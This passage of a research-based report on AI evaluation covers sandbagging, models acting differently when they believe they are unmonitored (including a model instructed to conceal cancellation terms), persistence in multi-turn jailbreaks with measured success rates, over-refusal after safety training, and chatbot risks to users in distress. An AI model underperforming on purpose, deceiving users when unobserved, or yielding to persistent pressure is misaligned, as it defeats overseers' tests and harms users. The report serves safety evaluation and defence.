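| The requested detail only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Xu derives a formula for the trade-off. If P is the share of leaks that appear in the parts the monitor compares, and β is the probability that none of those parts changes for a harmless reason, then

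balanced accuracy = ½(1 + P × β)

Suppose 80 percent of leaks appear in the phone number, which never changes without a leak, and 20 percent appear in a passing remark. Comparing the number alone gives a score of ½(1 + 0.8) = 90 percent. If the remark changes without a leak in one replay out of ten, comparing both raises the score to 95 percent, but if it does so in half of them, the score falls to 75 percent. The bank can raise the score by comparing meanings instead of wording, since a remark's meaning changes less often than its wording. It still can't catch a leak in a part of the reply that it didn't think to compare.

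Even a 0.9 percent false alarm rate is high if leaks are rare. If one session in 10,000 leaks data, a million sessions contain 100 leaks. The narrow comparison would catch nearly all the leaks in the phone number, but it would also flag about 9,000 clean sessions.

Replaying an agent's actions can also repeat their effects, such as sending a payment twice. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, replays steps without letting them take effect. It runs versions with the user's request masked and with the material the agent has read cleaned, to find out whether the request or the material is causing the agent's next action.

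Sometimes the second run needed to reveal a leak is already in the records. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2018) describes a real leak in a website for managing academic conferences. An author's page listed two papers as pending. In the "session" column, one had the same entry as an accepted paper, and the other was blank, like a rejected paper. The author could work out both decisions before the conference announced them. A monitor that judges each run alone can usually discard it afterwards, but one that looks for leaks like this has to keep old runs and compare each new one with them.

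### Deliberate underperformance and behaviour under test

Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where a model changes its verdict on a claim to agree with the user. If the user is right, an honest model and a sycophantic one give the same answer, so the monitor also needs a run in which the user takes the opposite view. Monitors with one transcript again scored about 50 percent. With an actual second run and a rule, they averaged 83.9 percent, but individual models ranged from 50 to 100 percent. A monitor that works well for data leaks may therefore fail on another property that takes two runs to detect.

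Xu did not test sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and calls its connection to the experiment an analogy. The analogy is close, because a model that fails a test of hacking skills may lack the skills or be hiding them, and its wrong answers can look the same either way.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform. One team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were decoys that didn't hold back. The team could prove that a model was holding back by running each test with and without the password, but the auditors didn't have it. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

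The hardest models to catch had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model. In Xu's terms, this pushes the total variation distance between the outputs of a model that can't do the task and one that won't towards zero. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both underperforming models, so it is a useful remedy. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. With so few models and one team of auditors, the contest can't give a general detection rate.

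A single set of results can reveal hidden knowledge in one case, when the score is far below chance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 of 100 questions right. A score of 10 or lower would happen by luck only about once in 7,000 tests, so it suggests the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this principle to detect patients who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small language models told to underperform, but the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A capable model could also escape detection by aiming for a score of 25.

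It is harder still to find out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. The tester needs to compare that behavior with a run in which the model believes nobody is testing it, but every run the tester stages is a test. Telling the model that nobody is watching may not work, because it may suspect a trick.

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model believe that nobody was monitoring its conversation. They instructed Kimi K2.6, an open model, to pursue a hidden sales goal only when it was confident that nobody would read the conversation. A customer then asked whether there was anything she should know before she paid for a subscription. When told that monitoring was off, the model concealed the unfavourable cancellation terms in 11 percent of runs, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the notice was probably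 a trap. After Haroen and colleagues trained it on invented documents that made the notice credible, the rate rose to 90 percent. Without the notice, the training raised the rate only from 3 to 14 percent.

They used the same approach for underperformance, with documents saying that high scores would count as a sign of danger. The share of questions the model deliberately failed rose from 43 to 96 percent, but stayed at zero when the same questions came without a warning.

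The researchers gave these models their hidden goals. Haroen and colleagues first looked for natural examples in 13 open models and found none. They also warn that their method can reveal a hidden tendency but can't rule one out, since a model may not believe the documents.

Evidence from ordinary models is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), an earlier study found that only 5 of 25 models changed their compliance by more than 1 percent when they believed they were being observed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had little effect on their answers. Test results can also mislead in either direction, since, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, a model may behave well because it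 is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

This affects how much a clean monitoring record can show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no sandbagging. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is better than most models the company has tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows, ranking among the most capable, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Monitoring can catch a model that writes about holding back, but if the model doesn't write about it, a deliberately poor answer may look like any other poor answer.

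### Whether comparisons can reveal motives

Even two runs that match perfectly don't show why a model behaved well. Xu acknowledges that a system might recognise a replay and behave well because of it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues more generally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that any finite set of tests is consistent with several policies, some of which would lead to bad behaviour in other situations.

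He illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid without falling into lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails. Another avoids it when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent, so nobody could have told them apart from these results. When half the guardrails were missing, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.4 percent.

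A failure outside the test doesn't reveal the agent's motive either. Santos-Grueiro describes a third agent that doesn't seek shortcuts but has learned to depend on the guardrails, so it fails when they are missing. This agent and the one that takes shortcuts may both pass the test and fail outside it, but they need different repairs. He concludes that verifying a model's actual aims requires evidence beyond its inputs and outputs, such as its internal activations.

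*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with at least moderate accuracy for each of six models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave.

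Internal evidence also has limits. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, a detector that read activations identified one underperforming model but also raised false alarms on honest models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Santos-Grueiro agrees that nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature corresponds to reliably good behaviour. Researchers also have to check such a detector against models whose behaviour they already know, which again requires comparing runs.

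Comparisons can at least eliminate some explanations. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client used its product to watch and target an ethnic minority. In 65 percent of runs, the model added a warning to the email. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- With harmless material in place of the surveillance report, the rate fell to zero.
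- With only the ethical content removed, it fell to 35 percent, so ethical concern was important but wasn't the whole explanation.
- With the email addressed to the company's board, it was 88 percent, compared with 29 percent for a reporter and 23 percent for a regulator. A model that mainly wanted public accountability should have warned the reporter and the regulator more often.

They found such changes by far the most effective way to test their hypotheses. The main difficulty is knowing everything a change affects. For instance, removing the ethical content might also make the client look like less of a financial risk.

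*Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether several models gave biased answers because they secretly believed they were in a test. Adding a sentence that told them they were in a test greatly reduced the bias. If the models had already believed this, the sentence should have made no difference, so that belief is an unlikely cause of the bias.

Comparison can also reveal influences that a model's explanation leaves out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes research in which hints often changed models' answers to exam questions, but the models' written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint only 20 to 30 percent of the time. For a similar reason, Anthropic doesn't treat the explanations from one of its automated investigation tools as established fact. It evaluates the tool on experiments that measure whether editing the prompt changes the behaviour.

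How much the objection matters depends on what the bank wants to know. If a phone number changes when another customer's data changes, the bank has a leak to fix, and the assistant's motives are irrelevant. Motives can matter when the assistant underperforms on a test, because the remedy for a model that is hiding its abilities may not work on one that is confused by the test. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating such cases, starts from the premise that worrying behaviour alone doesn't establish bad intent. But if the assistant answers correctly until it reads that high scores will bring restrictions, the bank knows the assistant has the ability and should throw out the low score, whatever the reason for it.

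## Refusals under pressure in long conversations

A refusal that gives way after twenty messages is visible in a single run if someone reads that far, whereas finding a data leak or a hidden ability requires comparing runs. Most refusal tests stop after the first reply, but a real user who gets a refusal can ask again, give a reason or build on something the model has just written. Each exchange is added to the text the model reads before its next reply.

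### Fifty-one replies to the same user

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested how three open models respond to a user who persists with a harmful objective without using the trick wordings or personas of a typical jailbreak. A second copy of each model played the user and pursued two objectives, one about specialised medical advice such as drug doses and the other about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, marked every reply as safe or unsafe.

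For short conversations, the researchers built ten branching trees for each model and objective. In each tree, the model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and the branching continued until the tree held 2,048 conversations of six replies. For long conversations, they ran 2,500 conversations of 51 replies for each model and objective, without branching. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier marked as safe.

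| Model | Objective | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The first-reply figures come from only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees, so even a perfect safety score leaves a failure rate of up to about 14 percent plausible. The later drop is far larger than that. The conversations also continued after the model had given an unsafe reply, so the last column includes failures to recover as well as new failures. At least 85 percent of Gemma's long medical conversations contained an unsafe reply, since that many ended with one.

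The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the model got worse, and for much of the second half of the conversation the classifier marked around half or more of them as safe. Salmani and Lewis think the model was responding to the whole conversation, including its own earlier concessions, and not just to the latest message. That is plausible, but a mild message such as "go on" can still refer back to a harmful request.

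The study used only two objectives and one automated judge, so it can't establish how common the decline is. It also can't identify the cause, because the number of turns, the repetition and the model's concessions all increase together.

### More chances or worse odds

A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail, and it may also make failure more likely at each turn.

*TRACE*, the paper that supplied the earlier upper limit on the risk of a conversation, also has a lower limit. If a model that has stayed safe so far always has at least a probability p of failing at the next turn, then over T turns

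probability of at least one unsafe reply ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If a model has a 1 percent chance of failing at each turn, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6 percent over ten turns, about 39 percent over 50 and 63 percent over 100. The risk grows with length even if the model doesn't get any worse during the conversation. This calculation assumes that every conversation that is still safe has a 1 percent chance of failing at its next turn. An average of 1 percent across all users isn't enough, because failures can cluster in some conversations.

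In the experiment by Salmani and Lewis, the share of unsafe replies rose from between 0 and 15 percent at the first reply to between 39 and 62 percent at the sixth. Having more chances to produce an unsafe reply can't fully explain this rise, because if the odds had stayed constant, about the same share of replies would have been unsafe at every turn.

### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks on frontier models

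*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could rephrase refused requests, adopt a role or escalate gradually. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security products.

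To make the results comparable, the last column below gives the number of independent single-turn attempts needed for the chance of at least one success to match the measured success rate of one multi-turn attack.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Equivalent number of single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | About 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | About 10 |
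| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | About 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | About 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | About 2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | Fewer than 1 |

Anyone choosing a model by its single-turn score would badly misjudge several of the 15 tested. Nova 2 Lite had one of the worse single-turn scores but the best multi-turn score, and Amazon's two other Nova models also did much better in conversations. Conley and Chang don't establish why. They present the comparison as descriptive, not causal, and the two test sets differ in composition. They also tested the models without the filters a finished product might add, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

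The equivalent numbers suggest that someone who opened ten fresh chats with GPT-5.4 might do about as well as someone who persisted in one. In practice, it would probably take more than ten, because some requests fail every time. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) makes the general point that counting success at any of N turns gives the attacker N chances, so the fair comparison is with N single-turn attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly warns that one multi-turn method may beat another just because it has a larger search budget.

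Other tests give mixed results. *MultiBreak* (2026) used the same harmful goals in single-turn and multi-turn form and found that the multi-turn versions exposed more failures, with success rising as the number of turns increased. *APort Vault* (2026), which tests whether agents make payments they shouldn't, found that multi-turn attacks had an advantage almost entirely in one family, based on forged receipts. Without outside safeguards, these attacks succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The other five families together went from 9 successes to 18, in more than 30,000 attempts of each kind. A high average success rate for multi-turn attacks can therefore come from a single effective technique.

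A gap also appears in Anthropic's child-safety tests of a more recent model, Claude Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt, 99.90 percent of its replies to single harmful requests were harmless, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84 percent of multi-turn conversations. If it failed at a constant rate of 0.1 percent per turn, a conversation would need about 174 turns to have a 16 percent chance of a failure. Either failure became more likely during the conversations, or the conversations were a harder test from the start. They may well have been harder, since another Claude model played the user, with a persona and tactics written by policy experts.

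Anthropic's reviewers found that, across several subjects, the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The child-safety score for conversations rose to 100 percent when the model was given the safety instructions from the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service.

### Why good training scores don't settle the matter

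Refusal training usually uses a fixed list of prompts. At turn 10 of a conversation, though, the model's input is the new message plus the previous nine turns, much of which the model wrote itself. If a bank's assistant answers an early question about passcode fraud in too much detail, that detail becomes part of the input for its next reply, and its training set may have had nothing similar.

*TRACE* proves that, without further assumptions, a good score on the training prompts puts no useful limit on what happens in such a conversation. The proof takes a finite training set and opens the conversation with a message longer than any prompt in the set. Every later history contains that message, so none can match a training prompt.

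Two models can behave identically on every training prompt, and so have the same training loss (the number that training is meant to reduce), while on all other prompts one always answers safely and the other never does. In a conversation of T turns that includes none of the training prompts, the safe model gives no unsafe replies and the unsafe one gives T.

Real models are unlikely to resemble either extreme, because they carry over what they learn to new prompts. The example shows only that the loss can't be treated as a guarantee.

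A low loss can also hide a weakness within a single answer. Preference training compares a safe answer with a rejected answer to the same request, and the loss depends on how much training has raised the probability of the whole safe answer relative to the whole rejected one. A model might begin a rejected answer half the time and, once it has begun, finish it 99 percent of the time. If training cuts the chance of beginning to one in 1,000 and changes nothing else, the complete rejected answer becomes 500 times less likely, which lowers the loss. But a user who gets the model past the opening words still has a 99 percent chance of getting the rest.

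### When training on single requests carries over

The same paper gives conditions under which training on single requests does limit the risk of a whole conversation. The idea is that very different conversations can lead to the same harmful goal. If training strongly suppresses unsafe text for that goal, and the suppression survives the change of setting, it should help in conversations the model has never seen. The bound is

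expected number of unsafe replies ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

Its five terms are:

- **B, the risk budget.** Follow the trained model through its conversations under attack. At each point where an unsafe next token is possible, note how probable the original model would have made one, and add up these probabilities.
- **ρ, coverage.** This is the share of B at points that training covers. To count as covered, a point needs a training request with the same harmful intent, on which training has achieved the suppression Δ.
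- **Δ, suppression.** Training has divided the probability of an unsafe token on those requests by at least e^Δ. A hundredfold cut corresponds to Δ ≈ 4.6.
- **ε, slack.** Unsafe probabilities may be different in the conversation from what they are on the matching training request, by a factor of up to e^ε. The slack counts twice because the proof needs this comparison once for the trained model and once for the original.
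- **L, leakage.** This adds up any increases in unsafe probability at points that training does not cover.

Some invented numbers show which terms matter most. Let B be 0.8 and L be 0.02.

| Coverage | Suppression | Slack | Upper limit on unsafe replies per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100-fold | 3-fold | 0.16 |
| 90% | 100-fold | 10-fold | 0.82 |
| 50% | 100-fold | 3-fold | 0.46 |
| 50% | Complete | 3-fold | 0.42 |

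A limit of 0.16 also means that at most 16 percent of conversations contain an unsafe reply. In the second row, the tenfold slack applies twice and cancels the hundredfold suppression, so training brings no improvement. In the last row, training completely removes the risk in the cases it covers, but half the budget lies outside those cases.

Even a favourable result would not by itself prove that the trained model is safer than the original. B applies the original model's probabilities to the trained model's conversations. An attacker who adapts to each model might lead the trained one into situations that the original would never have reached. B could then be much larger than the original model's actual risk, so a result well below B could still exceed that risk.

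B can also exceed the number of turns, in which case the bound may rule out nothing. A certificate for conversations would need the right-hand side to be below 1. *TRACE* does not estimate coverage, slack or leakage for any model, so the evidence that its training works comes from the experiments.

### What 400 single-turn examples achieved

The training set for those experiments had 400 harmful requests, each with a safe answer and a rejected one, and no conversations. The method gives extra weight to words in a safe answer that lead towards a refusal later in that answer. It finds these words by comparing the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. In a rejected answer, it targets selected words and their likely substitutes, so that the model is less able to say the same thing in another way.

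Across five open models and seven multi-turn attacks, the mean attack success rate was 28.98 percent with the new method and 52.81 percent with earlier methods. The new method had the lowest rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. On one model, Qwen-3.6-27B, all the earlier methods raised the success rate of multi-turn attacks, from 47.14 percent before training to between 54.68 and 59.40 percent, while the new method reduced it to 34.43 percent. Refusal training on single requests can therefore give a model too little protection in conversations, or even make it more vulnerable.

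This is a large improvement, but it leaves a lot of risk. The most successful attack, an automated one that plans and adapts its approach, still worked 53.96 percent of the time on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two single-turn attacks succeeded at most 3.27 percent of the time after training, while the multi-turn attacks averaged 27.14 percent. That model also refused more harmless requests, rejecting 17.23 percent of the safe prompts in one test, up from 5.48 percent.

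The models answered by greedy decoding, which can miss rare failures, so success rates might be higher under ordinary random sampling. The researchers also tuned the method on Llama-3.1-8B with the same tests they report, which may inflate the results for that model. This is less of a concern for the other four models, which used similar settings.

Two of the seven attacks replayed fixed user messages, and the other five adapted to the model's replies. On the three smaller models, training reduced the average success rate of the replayed attacks from 44–63 percent to 16–20 percent, and that of the adaptive attacks from about 62 percent to 30–32 percent. The two kinds of attack also differ in other ways, but a fixed set of test conversations probably makes a retrained model look safer than it is.

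### What an output check can still catch

Many of these failures end in a reply that is plainly unsafe. A fraudster might take fifteen messages to get the bank's assistant to write a full passcode-theft script, but a stateless monitor can recognise the script without seeing those messages. In the study by Salmani and Lewis, a reply counted as a failure only if an automatic classifier flagged it, so the same classifier running live could have blocked every recorded failure. Blocking those replies would also have kept the unsafe text out of the conversation history, which might have slowed the later decline.

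A monitor is also more likely to miss at least one unsafe reply in a long conversation. If it misses 5 percent of unsafe replies, and each miss is independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten unsafe replies will get through. It makes sense to end the conversation, or pass it to a person, after a few blocked replies instead of letting the user keep trying.

Checking each reply separately can miss harm that builds up over a conversation in which no single reply is unsafe, as in the ruinous mortgage conversation. In some of Anthropic's tests on influence operations, such as covert propaganda campaigns, a simulated user asks for ordinary-looking help with editing text, sorting posts or fixing code, and gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. Anthropic grades each conversation as a whole, so a grader can consider the combined effect of the replies.

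The bound in *TRACE* and the simpler sum of per-turn risks both miss these cases because they count only unsafe replies. The *TRACE* bound also assumes that each unsafe reply contains at least one identifiably unsafe token.

### Dividing the red-teaming budget

Testing with long conversations takes more model replies to reach the same statistical confidence than testing with short ones. The table shows three ways a red team could use 1,000 model replies, and what the team could conclude at 95 percent confidence if it found no failures.

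| Test | Number of independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single requests | 1,000 | 0.3% per request |
| 100 conversations of ten replies | 100 | 3% per conversation |
| 20 conversations of 50 replies | 20 | 14% per conversation |

The single requests give the tightest limit, but they don't measure the risk in long conversations, so a bank whose customers can chat for an hour also needs some of the long tests, even though their limits are loose. To find weaknesses with less effort, the red team can save a conversation at the point where the model starts to waver and sample many replies from there, much as Salmani and Lewis did with their trees. Those replies share a history, so the team shouldn't count them as separate conversations when it calculates a limit.

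Conley and Chang recommend a manual review whenever a model's single-turn and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of their 15 models exceeded that threshold, and three of those eight had a higher single-turn rate. The figures are much easier to interpret if the red team also reports how many turns and restarts it allowed, whether success at any turn counted, and how each type of attack performed. A control group with the same number of separate single-turn attempts would show whether the conversation itself made a difference. After retraining, the team's tests should include attackers that adapt to the new model.

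### Choosing the training data

The coverage term suggests adding missing kinds of harmful goals to the training data before adding more wordings of familiar ones. Training on four hundred single requests was surprisingly effective. A developer could reduce the slack by adding examples that begin partway through a conversation, including some where the model has already said too much and should stop. The earlier turns in these examples should contain the current model's own replies, and the developer would need to collect new ones as training changes the model's responses. The same additions could extend safe-completion training, which also scores one answer at a time.

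The training set also needs long, harmless conversations about sensitive subjects. Otherwise the model may learn to treat persistence as a sign of bad intent and refuse a nurse who asks a fifth question about drug doses.

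## ChatGPT and users in distress

Tests of long adversarial conversations use simulated users who keep pushing for a prohibited answer. Someone in distress usually isn't trying to get one, but may talk to the same chatbot every day for months. The model can still give a prohibited answer late in those conversations. It can also do harm without giving one, if the person sleeps less, sees fewer people and comes to depend on the chatbot.

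### What OpenAI acknowledged in 2025

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide. His parents say ChatGPT assisted him, according to an August 2025 Gizmodo article, *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues report in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 viewpoint in JMIR Mental Health, that he had talked with ChatGPT for months and that more than 3,000 messages concerned his mental health and suicidal thoughts. According to OpenAI, a court has since coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

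OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI was already training ChatGPT to direct people who expressed suicidal intent to professional help, and its classifiers automatically blocked replies that went against that training. Both safeguards sometimes failed. The model might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that went against its training. The classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of a reply and let it through.

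Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress. It estimated that the company's latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations selected because OpenAI thought the model was likely to fail in them. Morrin and colleagues describe a graph from a 40-turn test in which the share of desirable replies fell as the conversation went on for the August version of GPT-5 but was more stable for the October version. 404 Media reports on another test, in which chatbots talked to someone showing signs of delusion and the safer models became more cautious over time. Long conversations therefore don't have to weaken a model's safeguards.

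OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rate hasn't changed, that is about 1.5 million people a week.

### Notes carried from one conversation to the next

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes two changes. The first is training the model to read a request in light of earlier messages. Morrin and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an example in which a user mentions a recent job loss, then asks for factual information that could help someone end their life, and GPT-5 supplies it. A tourist could ask the same question, and only the remark about the job suggests that the user may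 be at risk. The new training builds on safe-completion, so the model should withhold the dangerous part and still offer any help it safely can.

The second change addresses signs of danger that appear across separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a safety summary, a short factual note about earlier events that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long the model should consider it. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

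A summary lets the model draw on months of chat without rereading it all. But the model that writes the summary has to choose what to include before anyone knows what the user will ask next. If a man mentions in passing that he has found a new home for his dog, the model may leave the remark out because it looks trivial, even though it could change the meaning of a question he asks three days later.

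OpenAI reports how much more often the model gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations. The figures for separate conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI gives no baselines and doesn't say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. Either way, the new rate of safe responses can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how high the earlier rate can have been. The last two columns show those limits.

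| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier score, if relative | Highest possible earlier score, if in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

On either reading, the earlier model failed at least a third of the long self-harm tests. The current failure rate could be almost anything, because a relative gain of 50 percent could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent safe or from 20 to 30 percent. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so none of these scores would describe ordinary use.

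Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. If the scale starts at 1, a factuality average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries have a small flaw and score 4, or that about one in six is completely wrong and scores 1, with the rest scoring 5 in either case. A mistake in a summary can affect later conversations until OpenAI deletes the summary, whereas a mistake in an ordinary reply may do little damage after the chat ends.

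### Independent tests

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published tests of 77 model variants from several developers. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and automatic judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic.

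The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task; some models would help write farewell notes. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says that models are poor at noticing distress in such cases and still help. OpenAI's training on context should reduce this kind of mistake. The consumer apps displayed banners pointing to sources of help but were otherwise not generally safer than the versions developers use.

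Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, while the most serious known cases ran for months. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) get closer to those cases with DelusionEval, which tests how models reply when the earlier messages come from real transcripts of users who suffered psychological harm. However, the user in the transcript can't react to the new model's replies. A simulated user can, but nobody knows how closely it resembles a real person after a thousand messages.

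### Privacy and overreaction

A safety summary may record that someone was suicidal, which is among the most sensitive kinds of personal data. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps the summaries or whether users can read or correct them. People may also reveal less if they know that a remark will carry over into later chats. Morrin and colleagues point out that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least.

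OpenAI has had to weigh privacy against safety before. In August 2025 it was sending human reviewers conversations about plans to harm others, and the reviewers could refer an imminent threat to the police. To respect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Summaries limited to one user are also less intrusive than records linked across accounts.

As with data leaks, false alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose a classifier detects 90 percent of the users who show suicidal intent in a given week and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If 0.15 percent of users show such intent, as OpenAI estimates, nearly nine out of ten flags would be mistaken. OpenAI makes the same point about its own detection, which it compares to screening for a rare disease.

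How much harm a mistaken flag does depends on what the model does next. Asking a novelist whether she is all right does little harm, but refusing to discuss her plot for a month would be a real nuisance. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with summaries and those written without them. This is reassuring for most users, but wrongly flagged users would account for a small share of everyday chats, so even strong dislike among them would barely change the average.

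A correct flag can lead to a poor response too. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult. Research on psychotherapy links premature endings to worse outcomes, and crisis-line research suggests that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt de-escalation. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful. Even experts often disagree about the right reply. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI in 2025 agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

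### Harm without an unsafe message

Context can help a model only if one of its replies should have been different. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where there may be no such reply. It defines interaction harms as gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships through repeated use. The paper's example is a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every response passes the usual safety tests, but the student grows more emotionally dependent and the system gradually shapes the student's decisions.

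Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention that narrows around the chatbot as warning signs. They argue that testing only for dangerous text may be like aiming an alcohol programme only at people who already have jaundice. They want evaluators to follow the whole dialogue and record when the signs first appear, how they build up and whether the model challenges false beliefs.

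Even a complete transcript may not be enough, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind. Morrin and colleagues therefore propose asking users after a conversation how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would also find out how the person slept that night and what they did afterwards.

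Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, write that one mention of depressive thoughts reveals much less than a trend over many sessions. They recommend having people repeatedly answer established questionnaires on loneliness, dependence and well-being over a long period. Software that estimates such scores from a user's writing is so far a weak substitute. Many new tests still measure only text. For example, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, use 809 measures of whether models support human flourishing, but apply them to simulated conversations.

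Suppose a user's loneliness score rises from 40 to 50 over six months of daily chats. The chatbot may have made her lonelier, or she may have turned to it because her marriage was ending. Even a complete record of her messages and questionnaires can't settle the question, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Researchers need to compare her with similar people who used it less, preferably people assigned at random to use it less. They may therefore be able to measure a harm to one person only as an average difference between groups.

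### What trials have found

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees, for example through humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

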